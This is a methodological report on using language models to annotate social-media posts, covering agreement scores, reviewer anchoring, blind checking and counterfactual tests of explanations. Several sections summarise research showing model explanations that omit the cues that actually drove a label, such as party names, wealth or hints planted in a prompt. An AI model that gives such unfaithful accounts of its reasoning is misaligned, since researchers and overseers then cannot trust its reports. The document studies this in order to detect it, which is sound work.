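Some datasets of "misinformation" contain no veracity labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), six models labeled 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 US election at temperature zero. The labels were conspiracy, sensationalism, speculation, hate speech and satire, and a post could have several or none. The final labels come from majority votes among three models.

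Wang and colleagues checked the models by having three crowd workers label each of 1,000 of the posts. The majority vote of three models, averaged over the possible trios, matched the workers' majority with a kappa of 0.62 for conspiracy, 0.31 for speculation and 0.23 for satire. Voting was hardly better than using one good model, since GPT-4o alone also reached 0.62 on conspiracy. Votes among five models did slightly worse than votes among three.

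Wang and colleagues emphasise recall, which averaged 0.85 for speculation and reached 0.90 with the best trio. A model can achieve high recall by applying a label freely, and the individual models labelled between 33% and 59% of all posts as speculation. The low kappa for speculation suggests that the workers would not have given many of those posts that label.

The models agreed with one another on *speculation* much more than the workers did (kappa 0.58 against 0.21). This may only mean that the models respond to the same wording in the same way. None of the categories requires checking whether a claim is true, and Wang and colleagues say that their labels can't be compared directly with those of fact-checkers. If someone had posted about Norwell's shops before the register published its figures, *speculation* would have been a fair label whatever the figures turned out to be.

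### When fact-checkers disagree

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits the score that any model can get against them. Pairs of the three hired fact-checkers agreed on 59.3% of posts, so a model that always gave the majority rating would match an individual fact-checker on at most 80%. It would reach 80% if all three agreed on 39% of posts and split two to one on the rest. On posts like these, a model that matched one fact-checker 95% of the time would have had to learn that person's habits or see the verdicts in advance.

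PolitiFact's published ratings don't show this kind of disagreement, because its editors settle on one rating before publication. A model's score against these ratings measures its agreement with one organisation's decisions. Another organisation might have rated some of the same claims a step higher or lower, especially around "half true".

Two people can also agree on the facts and still label a post differently, because one judges the central claim and the other judges the impression it leaves. Wack and Warren examined 171 corrections from Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to posts. X had displayed these corrections under posts that Grok judged true. In 57% of them, the writer said that the central claim was false. In another 37%, the writer did not dispute the claim but objected to its framing, to missing or outdated information, or to a lesser detail. A model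 sorted the notes without a human check, so these shares are approximate. The writers were volunteers, but professional fact-checkers could easily disagree in the same way. If a third of Norwell's shops had closed and most of those had reopened two streets away, one fact-checker might rate the post *true* and another *false*.

The car-ban team can remove some of this disagreement by asking separately in its codebook whether the stated fact is correct and whether the post leaves out something that would change a reader's conclusion. Where the fact-checkers still differ, the team should keep each person's rating as well as the majority label. If two of them rate a post *false* and the third *uncertain*, a model that labels it *uncertain* has made a smaller mistake than one that labels it *true*, but scoring against the majority label alone would treat both as equally wrong.

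## Asking the model for written explanations

A team that wants a reason for each label has to decide whether the model should write the reason before or after the label. The model generates each token based only on the text before it, so the reason can influence the label only if it comes first.

Many prompts ask for the label before the explanation. By the time the model writes "The author is being sarcastic" about the Norwell post, it has already written *against*, so that sentence cannot have caused the label. At best, the sentence describes an earlier step in the computation. If the model has wrongly written *for*, it will probably go on to write a justification for that label.

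A prompt can instead ask for the reason first, an order that *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) calls "explain-then-predict". The model then predicts the label from text that includes the reason, so the reason can change the label. But the reason may still omit something that influenced the label. Suppose the profile line "Proud member of the Green Party" leads the model to write "The author welcomes the plan", and that sentence makes *for* the most probable label. The sentence helped to produce the label, but it doesn't mention the profile line.

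The team can also have the model label every post without giving reasons, then ask it to explain selected labels. These follow-up questions cannot affect existing labels, and they cost little if the team asks only about puzzling cases. A reasoning model's intermediate steps can shape the label, just as an explanation written before the label can, but they are often long, and some companies show users only a summary.

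### How the request changes the labels

Asking a model for a reason can change its label even when the reason is written too late to affect it, because the request is in the prompt from the start. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with and without such a request on GPT-3.5 and two other models. The explanations seem to have come after the labels, since the researchers deleted everything after the word "explanation" before extracting a label.

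In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) also used GPT-3.5 but asked for the reason before the label. Their comparison prompt gave the same definitions and asked only for a label. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-3.5 labelled correctly in each study.

| Task | Order | Label only | With a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of replies to rumours | Label first | 60% | 64% |
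| Toxic comments | Label first | 71% | 71% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Label first | 46% | 36% |
| Framing of news headlines | Label first | 67% | 55% |
| Hate speech | Reason first | 63% | 65% |
| Liberal or conservative Reddit posts | Reason first | 72% | 74% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Reason first | 68% | 63% |
| Offensive tweets | Reason first | 80% | 73% |

On three further tasks that Abraham and colleagues tested, the score moved by less than one point.

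The fall on film reviews came with a large shift towards the middle category. GPT-3.5 labelled 20% of the reviews neutral when prompted for only a label, and 54% when prompted for an explanation as well. Human annotators had labelled 18% neutral. Atreja and colleagues do not know why this happened. A similar shift might explain the gain on rumours, where 84% of the replies were comments that neither supported, denied nor questioned the rumour. In the car-ban study, if adding "and explain your answer" to the prompt caused such a shift, the model would label many supporters and opponents *neutral*.

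In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) found a clearer benefit from asking for the reason before the label. GPT-4 applied nine categories to newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. Its average kappa with the human labels was 0.59 without reasons and 0.68 with them. Kappa for the category *Activist* rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but for three of the nine categories it changed by 0.02 or less. The comparison may favour the reason-first prompt, because Dunivin had refined the category definitions by reading the reasons GPT-4 gave.

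*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested two models that reason without a special prompt, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found them only marginally more accurate than the best non-reasoning models. The difference was statistically significant in one of four comparisons, and in that comparison on only two of five datasets. Both models are now well out of date.

Asking for more elaborate reasons may also lower accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), models sorted images with 93.8% accuracy when they gave only a label, and 90.1% when they also had to justify it in formal logic, which few teams will ask for.

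Because these results are so mixed, the car-ban team should test its prompt with and without a request for reasons on its own hand-labelled sample, comparing both accuracy and the share of posts in each category. It should then use one version for the whole collection, because adding the request halfway through could change the labels.

### Using reasons to repair a codebook

Even unfaithful explanations can show a team where its codebook is unclear. In *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 apply 13 yes-or-no categories to 100 of Donald Trump's tweets and give a reason after each label. They treat these reasons as an aid to human reviewers and warn against reading them as an account of the model's inner workings.

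Some of GPT-3.5's explanations showed that it had applied a rule too loosely. It put a tweet about Kirstjen Nielsen, Trump's Secretary of Homeland Security, in the category for mentions of his immediate family, on the grounds that she belonged to his "political family". It also labelled a tweet about the Democrats as referring to an individual person, because a party is "a group of individuals".

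GPT-3.5 applied other rules too strictly. It coded a tweet thanking Florida Highway Patrol troopers as not mentioning the police, with the explanation that the patrol is "a specific branch of law enforcement". It also coded a tweet about border security as unrelated to immigration, although the codebook gave the southern border as an example.

Agreement scores alone could easily have hidden these mistakes. For the family category, the model scored 0.96 against the original human labels on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when a category is rare. But the model applied that category to only three tweets, including the one about Nielsen.

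The reasons also helped to distinguish unclear rules from tasks GPT-3.5 could not do. The model reported hashtags in 57 of the 100 tweets, while the human coders found them in 12 or 13. In one case it cited "#Lowest", but the tweet contained only the word "Lowest". GPT-3.5 processes text in chunks that are often longer than one character. Chew and colleagues doubt that rewording the prompt could fully solve this problem, but a text search finds hashtags reliably.

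The model sometimes caught a human coder's mistake. For example, one of the two coders had overlooked a mention of Melania Trump, and the model's explanation made the oversight obvious.

Dunivin used the model's reasons in the same way and then rewrote the rules. One of the Du Bois categories covered passages in which academics engage with his legacy. Human coders understood its original title, "Academic Repute", but GPT-4 interpreted it as Du Bois's reputation as an academic, not his reputation among academics. Dunivin rewrote the category many times without success, then changed the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics". The labels improved dramatically, even with the original description. The category's final kappa was 0.63, so many disagreements remained.

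Dunivin revised a rule when several of the model's reasons showed the same misreading, then ran the same passages again and checked both the labels and the reasons. Some revisions corrected the labels on those passages but introduced errors on others that had been labeled correctly. The final scores therefore come from 111 passages not used for the revisions.

Later work suggests why a category's title can matter more than its definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave small open-weight models the codebooks from three political science projects and read a sample of one model's answers. The model labelled a call for more education funding as welfare, although the codebook said that this category "excludes education". It also labelled a demonstration as a *rally*, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence.

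Besides examining the models' explanations, Halterman and Keith swapped the category names so that each name stood above another category's definition. The models did worse, which suggests that they were relying partly on the names rather than the definitions. Current large models probably follow definitions better, but choosing clear names takes little effort.

Suppose the car-ban team's model labels "This ban is an outrage, and March is far too soon" as *neutral* and explains, "The author complains about the start date, which does not count as opposition." The team wrote that rule so that nobody would infer opposition from such a complaint alone, but the model seems to have treated the complaint as cancelling out the rest of the post. The team could fix the rule by changing it to "Ignore complaints about the start date, and label the stance that the rest of the post takes."

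The team would then rerun the model on this post, on other posts that mention March, and on some that do not. The model's reason was only a clue, and possibly misleading, so the team should judge the new rule by whether it improves labels on posts the team did not use to write it. A new explanation that quotes the rule does not prove that the model followed it.

### Using reasons to find likely errors

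*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) describes a way to use explanations even if they are not true. The researchers asked models to label classroom talk and justify each label, then used the wording of the justifications to predict which labels were wrong. A team labelling social-media posts could use such predictions to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but it would have to establish on its own hand-labelled posts that wording correlates with error.

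*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that explanations of wrong labels cite more words that count against the true label. If there are only two possible labels, a word that counts against the true one counts in favour of the wrong one, so these words just support the label the model gave. A reviewer who does not know the true label cannot use the pattern directly.

### Asking GPT-4 to "motivate your response"

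Törnberg had GPT-4 guess politicians' parties from single tweets, then asked it to "motivate your response" for some difficult cases. One tweet praised an unnamed mother who might soon join the country's highest court. GPT-4 wrote that this was probably Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had nominated, and that the warm tone suggested a Republican. For a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month, which most human coders misclassified, it wrote that Republicans sometimes connect the subject with their opposition to abortion.

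These answers are good evidence that GPT-4 had the relevant background knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge when it guessed. Törnberg advises readers to treat the answers as post-hoc rationalisations, and says that nobody knows whether such inferences led to the labels.

He adds that people may be no different, citing Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible cause instead of the real one.

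Researchers have never been able to verify a student coder's reasons by asking for them, so they rely on codebooks, independent coding and agreement scores. They can use a model's labels with the same checks, without requiring a true account of how the model reached each one.

Comparing the model with people gives no reason to believe the model's explanations. If people's reasons are unreliable too, researchers should be more cautious about both. Törnberg relies a little on GPT-4's explanations when he concludes that it appears to work as human coders do, by drawing inferences from context. His better evidence is that GPT-4 correctly labelled tweets that the older models mislabelled. Those models depend more on associations between words and parties.

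Different human coders have different habits, and some of these show up as disagreement, whereas a single model can apply the same hidden habit to every post. But a model is much easier to test. The team can change the party in the author's profile and run the Norwell post again in a new session, while a human coder would probably remember the first version. Researchers therefore have less excuse for accepting a model's reasons without testing them than they do for a person's.

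### How explanations and suggestions affect reviewers

Models were already writing convincing explanations in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), people preferred model-written texts, including explanations, to the human-written references about half the time. The best models scored higher than the references on relevance, coherence, fluency and "faithfulness". Raters cannot see what caused a label, so the "faithfulness" score does not measure faithfulness as this report uses the term.

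A person checking a model's labels may accept one because it looks reasonable. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowd workers, who marked themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a model and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of them chose.

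For 200 excerpts from New York, the overlap between the workers' labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's average F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed.

The suggestions would also have changed a study's findings. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Agreement among workers became misleading too, because reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion can agree closely without having reached the same judgement independently. All five workers agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, but on 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

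The annotators were crowd workers doing a task that leaves a lot to interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist the suggestions more. Some of the suggestions the workers accepted may also have improved their labels. But the experiment leaves little doubt that those labels were no longer independent of the model's.

The workers saw labels without explanations. A persuasive explanation might make a reviewer less likely to reject a wrong label, while a poor one might help the reviewer notice a mistake. Either way, the reviewer is judging the model's argument as well as the post, and so is not an independent coder.

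This can badly distort a validation. In the car-ban team's check of 200 posts, the model and the coder disagreed on 24. If the coder had seen the model's labels first and accepted them for half of each kind of disagreement, agreement would have risen from 88% to 94%, kappa from 0.27 to 0.61, and recall for *against* from 30% to 61%. These scores would have improved without the model getting any better at finding opponents of the ban.

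### Blind checking

Some teams find blind checking, in which coders label the posts before seeing any of the model's output, too slow. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first corrected a model's labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

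Forty texts are a weak basis for that decision, given how large the effect was in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Nor does showing the labels always save time. In that experiment, workers who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Even if blind checking does take half as long again, the car-ban team needs it only for a sample of a few hundred posts. It could proceed as follows:

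1. Draw the sample at random and remove the model's labels and reasons, along with anything that hints at them, such as a file sorted by label.
2. Have each coder label the posts separately from the codebook, with a short reason for any difficult case. Lock these labels before anyone opens the model's.
3. Calculate agreement from the locked labels.
4. Give the disputed posts to another person, with both labels but no indication of which came from the model. If this person sees a reason for one label, they should see a reason for the other as well.
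5. Use the settled labels to correct the data and improve the codebook, but do not recalculate the agreement score from step 3. If the codebook changes, run the model again and measure agreement on a new sample.

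## Changing the post to see what drove the label

The author's party may have influenced the label even if the explanation never mentions it. The team can check by changing the party, running the post again and seeing whether the label changes.

### The procedure and a worked example

To test the effect of the profile line on stance labels, the team would proceed like this:

1. Draw a random sample of posts, remove the profile lines, and have the model label and explain each post.
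2. Run the same posts again in new sessions with nothing changed, and count the labels that differ. Some can differ even at zero temperature.
3. Add one cue to every post, here "Proud member of the Motorists' Party", and leave everything else alone. Run the posts and count the labels that differ from the first run.
4. Subtract the count in step 2 from the count in step 3.
5. Read the new explanation for each label that flipped in step 3, and note whether it mentions the party.

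Suppose the team does this with 300 posts. Six labels flip when the team reruns the posts unchanged, and 45 flip when it adds the party. The difference is 39 posts, or 13%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 17%, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Of the 45 new explanations, four mention the party.

About six of the 45 flips would probably have happened anyway, and the team cannot tell which. Even if all six are among the 41 posts whose explanations omit the party, 35 of the other 39 explanations omit the party even though it changed the label. So when this model's explanation doesn't mention the party, a reader cannot conclude that the party had no influence.

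The team cannot yet say that the party itself changed the labels. The plain repeat shows how much labels vary on their own, but not how much they change when any extra line is added to a post. If "Proud member of the Chess Club" flipped 20 labels, only about 25 of the 45 flips would be due to the party. A neutral line of similar length is therefore a better baseline than a plain repeat, and running both takes little extra work.

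*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) shows why a baseline matters. Five models explained a fixed decision, such as a rejected job application, for pairs of people who differed only in a demographic signal such as the name. The two explanations differed by 30 words on average, and all eight of Veldanda's measures showed statistically significant disparities. But the test asked only whether the absolute difference was above zero, which is true whenever the two texts differ. Comparing explanations for pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much of the 30-word difference came from the demographic signal.

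The direction of the flips also matters. If 38 of the 45 changed labels moved to *against* and seven moved away from it, the model now labels 31 more posts as against the ban. If 23 moved one way and 22 the other, the total barely changes, even though 45 labels still changed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for unmentioned influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, uses McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers that compares the number of flips in each direction. It would detect the first pattern but miss the second, so the team should report both counts.

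### Party names in Austrian manifestos

The best-known experiment of this kind on political labels was first run on human coders. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten coders mark 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The researchers removed the real party names and attached a randomly chosen one, or none, so a coder might read "We Greens stand for..." or "We Social Democrats stand for..." before the same policy.

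Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models at temperature zero. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions. The table shows how far each party name moved the labels compared with no name, in log-odds from a regression that controls for the statement. Positive numbers mean the party name made the labels more favourable to immigration. The standard errors are all about 0.2.

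| Party named | Human coders | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

People reacted only to the two parties at the ends of the spectrum, while the models reacted to all four. This contrast is clear for the Social Democrats but not for the People's Party. The People's Party gap, between −0.09 and −0.40, could be due to chance, and the models' effect is not significant in analyses without the controls for each statement.

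Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party names sway models more than people. In matching analyses, naming the Greens raised the chance of a *positive* label by 22 percentage points for the human coders and 46 for the models. But in their more conservative analysis, the models' figure was only 14 points. Log-odds also tend to be larger for a consistent coder, and a model at temperature zero is more consistent than ten different people. The models clearly used the party names, but it is less certain whether they relied on them more than people did.

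In the experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 on statements labelled as Social Democratic and 0.37 on those labelled as Freedom Party. Validating the car-ban labels with a single agreement score could hide a similar gap between the Greens and the Motorists' Party.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers studied labels but not explanations, and they used manifesto statements, which are more formal than posts. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that models' stance labels for tweets lean towards the stance of background material added to the prompt. For veracity, the closest test is the one in *From Leniency to Suspicion* that varied the poster's record with fact-checkers.

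*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human annotators of known gender, race and education, mostly on toxic or offensive comments. The models agreed with some groups slightly more than others, but the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset, and disagreement among the humans predicted the models' agreement far better than these demographic traits did. This is reassuring about bias towards particular groups of annotators, but a model can treat all annotators' views alike and still react to the party of the person who wrote the post.

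### Labels that shift without an added cue

Researchers have also looked for influences on labels without editing the texts. Their results are harder to interpret because several causes can produce the same pattern of errors.

*Two Wrongs, No Right*, the audit that found models softening strong stances, suggests that the cause may be social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the most acceptable-sounding answer instead of the most accurate one. Its stance test used 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of them *against*. Three small models labelled the same tweets at temperature zero with four versions of the prompt. The table shows the percentage each model labelled *against*.

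| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Stresses safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Describes the model as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Allows brief reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

The undercount is large in every cell, and these are real social-media posts, but the cause is less certain. If the models were avoiding an unwelcome answer, a reminder about safety should have made the undercount worse. It did for Zephyr and Mistral but not for Qwen. Small models may also miss opposition that a tweet implies but doesn't state.

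On other tasks, models used harsh labels too rarely or too often. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60% of harmless tweets as hate speech. The audit attributes the first to reluctance to use a harsh label and the second to reluctance to seem permissive. Both are possible, but a bias that can explain both too few and too many harsh labels needs a more direct test. A researcher could, for example, replace abortion with parking charges in a post, keep the rest of the wording, and check whether the label changes. The audit did not examine explanations. It scored only the final label, even though one prompt allowed the models to reason.

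A model may also apply its own idea of a category instead of the codebook's. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic language from social media, games, news comments and forums. Each dataset had its own definition of toxicity. The researchers asked the models to define toxicity in their own words, and found that labels were more accurate when a model's definition was close to the dataset's. More detailed prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors made with a basic prompt, and confident errors were especially hard to correct.

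Models do still respond to definitions. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a narrower definition than the task called for, the models labelled fewer texts as toxic, and they labelled more when the definition was broader. The models' confidence stayed about the same even when the definition was wrong for the task. The researchers asked the models to explain the concept but did not examine explanations of individual labels.

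The car-ban team can test a codebook rule the same way it tests a cue in a post. For example, it can delete the rule that a complaint about the start date is not opposition, then have the model label the posts that mention March again. If almost no labels change, the rule had little effect on those labels, even if the explanations quote it.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) uses statistics instead of edits to compare the causes of human and model labels. The data are 1,265 news articles that experts at AllSides, a site that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Chatterjee estimated how much an article's sentiment towards groups of topics affected the experts' labels and those of three models, adjusting for which topics the article covered.

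The expert labels and those of Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effects. GPT-4o mini showed a significant effect for one group of topics, and a version fine-tuned on ideology labels showed effects for three. The fine-tuned version was also the most accurate, with a macro F1 of 0.72 against 0.50 for the original model. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved the labels while teaching the model a shortcut that the experts did not use.

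The evidence for that shortcut is weak. Over the full set of articles, the effects were at most about 2% of the distance between two neighbouring labels, and finding a significant effect for the model but not for the experts does not show that the two differ. Nobody edited the articles, so other features that accompany sentiment could explain the effects. The study also did not cover social-media posts or explanations.

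### Whether the explanation mentions the cue

Most tests that compare a cue's effect with the explanation come from research on the safety and reliability of language models. None of the tests described below used stance or veracity labels on social-media posts, so their percentages are a poor guide to what the car-ban team would find, but the team could use the same methods.

In an early and influential 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a built-in bias, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Matton and colleagues used the same idea in a simple example, asking GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing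 else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for such cases. They trained small models to label pairs of sentences and explain the labels, then inserted words until a label changed. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the label from *neutral* to *contradiction*. The new label was correct, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person". The test counted this explanation as unfaithful because it did not mention "blue".

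The researchers found at least one such case for up to 37%, 52% and 59% of the test items in their three datasets. The program tried many insertions for each item and needed only one to work, so these figures measure how often such a search succeeds. Atanasova and colleagues stress that the figures are not the share of all explanations that are unfaithful.

### Mentions when the label did not flip

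A model could pass that test by repeating the whole post in every explanation, which would mention every cue that mattered along with everything that did not. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether explanations mention a cue more often when it has a larger effect.

They also measure the effect more finely than by counting flips. Suppose that adding the Motorists' Party to the plumbers post moves its probabilities from 51% *against*, 42% *neutral* and 7% *for* to 81%, 15% and 4%. At zero temperature the label is *against* both times, so a count of flips misses the change. The total variation distance captures it:

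$$TVD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. The three changes are 30, 27 and 3 points, so the distance is 30 points, or 0.30. The final score is the correlation, across many edits, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

The researchers tested three Llama 2 models on sentence pairs and common-sense questions. These results are for the largest model, which gave its label before its explanation.

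| Dataset | Flips where the explanation omits the word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations repeat much of the question, so they mention nearly every inserted word, whether or not it mattered. They therefore rank as the most faithful when omissions are counted, but the correlation shows that they are close to uninformative.

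The team does not need token probabilities, which many companies do not release. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* correlates flips with mentions directly, and this simpler score accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score. To use it, the team must also read the explanations for the 255 posts whose labels did *not* flip. The first three rows below show results the team might get, and the last shows what a much more faithful model might produce.

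| Party named after a flip (45 posts) | Party named without a flip (255 posts) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.00 |
| 43 | 243 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 13 | 0.72 |

In the second row, the model's explanations mention the party about 9% of the time whether or not it affected the label, so the four mentions don't indicate whether it did. In the third row, the explanations mention the party almost every time, which is just as uninformative.

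When flips are rare, mentions on unflipped posts lower the correlation a great deal, so brief explanations can look more faithful than thorough ones simply because they mention less. The team should report the mention rates for flipped and unflipped posts next to the correlation.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* applied these measures to 75 models and found that larger, more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. Its authors caution that on common-sense tasks the true reason for a correct answer usually sounds sensible, so a faithful explanation is also a plausible one. A label that depends on the party of the person who wrote the post is a harder case, because few readers would accept "the author belongs to the Motorists' Party" as a reason.

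### Comparing real influence with stated influence

Matton and colleagues chose questions where that conflict was likely. They used a second model to list the details in each question, such as a person's wealth or behaviour, and to rewrite the question with one detail removed or swapped. The effect of a detail is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the change, this time measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

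$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

$P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question and $Q$ is the distribution after the edit. The researchers then counted how often the explanations implied that the detail mattered. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between this count and the detail's measured effect across all the question's details, so a score of 1 means that the explanations stress details in proportion to their real effects.

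One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and it can answer "undetermined".

| Detail | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
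| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations always cited the question's ambiguity and never the men's wealth. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, which left the question no less ambiguous, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help. Its answers therefore depended on the wealth and hardly at all on the ambiguity. The researchers attribute this to safety training that steers models away from judging social groups. This resembles the social-desirability bias suspected in the abortion labels, but here an edit isolates the detail that triggered the caution.

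GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34. GPT-3.5's explanations also hid the influence of wealth, but its score was high because of the men's behaviour, which did affect its answers. A team that cares about one cue should check that cue's row as well as the overall score.

On 30 questions about social groups, with 50 answers to each, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals overlap heavily (GPT-4o's is 0.24 to 0.86 on the social questions), so this study does not establish a ranking. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, which would otherwise seem to contradict the finding that more capable models explain themselves more faithfully.

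### Hints given to reasoning models

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so they have more room to mention a cue. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The hints included a user's suggested answer and an answer visible in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

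Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged hints that relied on consistency 35.5% of the time and a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time. None of the six types of hint resembles an author's party.

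Where the team looks for an acknowledgement could matter more than which model it uses. In a keyword search, Young found one in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The gap can be much larger for particular combinations of model and hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) lists 82 cases in which a user made a suggestion to DeepSeek V3.2, and in 80 of them the reasoning acknowledged the suggestion but the answer did not. The explanation that a team stores beside each label is usually part of the final answer, so the team should also keep the reasoning if the service returns it.

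These percentages depend on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and when the hint was a user's suggestion, two of them agreed barely more than expected by chance. Differences in hints and scoring may also explain why *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues report 39%. Chua and Evans's comparison within one experiment is more useful, and there the DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time.

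Some newer models seldom follow planted hints. This is good for their answers, but it leaves researchers with few changed answers to use in judging the explanations.

### When the explanation changes but the verdict does not

A cue can also affect the explanation alone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open-weight models to choose the better of two summaries. In most pairs, the summaries paraphrased the same content. The researchers labeled each summary as written by a language model or an older program, and sometimes swapped the labels or replaced them with an uninformative badge.

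The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that matched the false label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models. The badge and the real labels had similar effects on the more susceptible models.

The paper also reports that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, unrelated texts score 0.5 and opposite texts score 1, so even a drift of 0.75 would put the two explanations halfway between unrelated and opposite. That is hard to believe when both justify the same verdict. The paper gives no confidence intervals either, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

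Tapwal and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model quotes evidence from the texts, scores the summaries from those quotations alone, and then gives a verdict. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, 5% to 22% of verdicts changed under this procedure, compared with 76% to 85% of ordinary verdicts. The improvement is partly because the procedure produced many more ties, which were the right answer for equal summaries and left less to revise. The car-ban team could adapt the procedure by asking the model for the words that express a stance before asking for the label, but it would still have to add the party line and count how many labels change.

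### When a flip is justified

Adding a party name may change what a post means. If the Freedom Party promises "a modern and objective immigration policy", an informed Austrian may reasonably expect restrictions, but would expect something else from the Greens. Some of the label changes that Vallejo Vera and Driggers counted as bias could therefore be sound interpretation.

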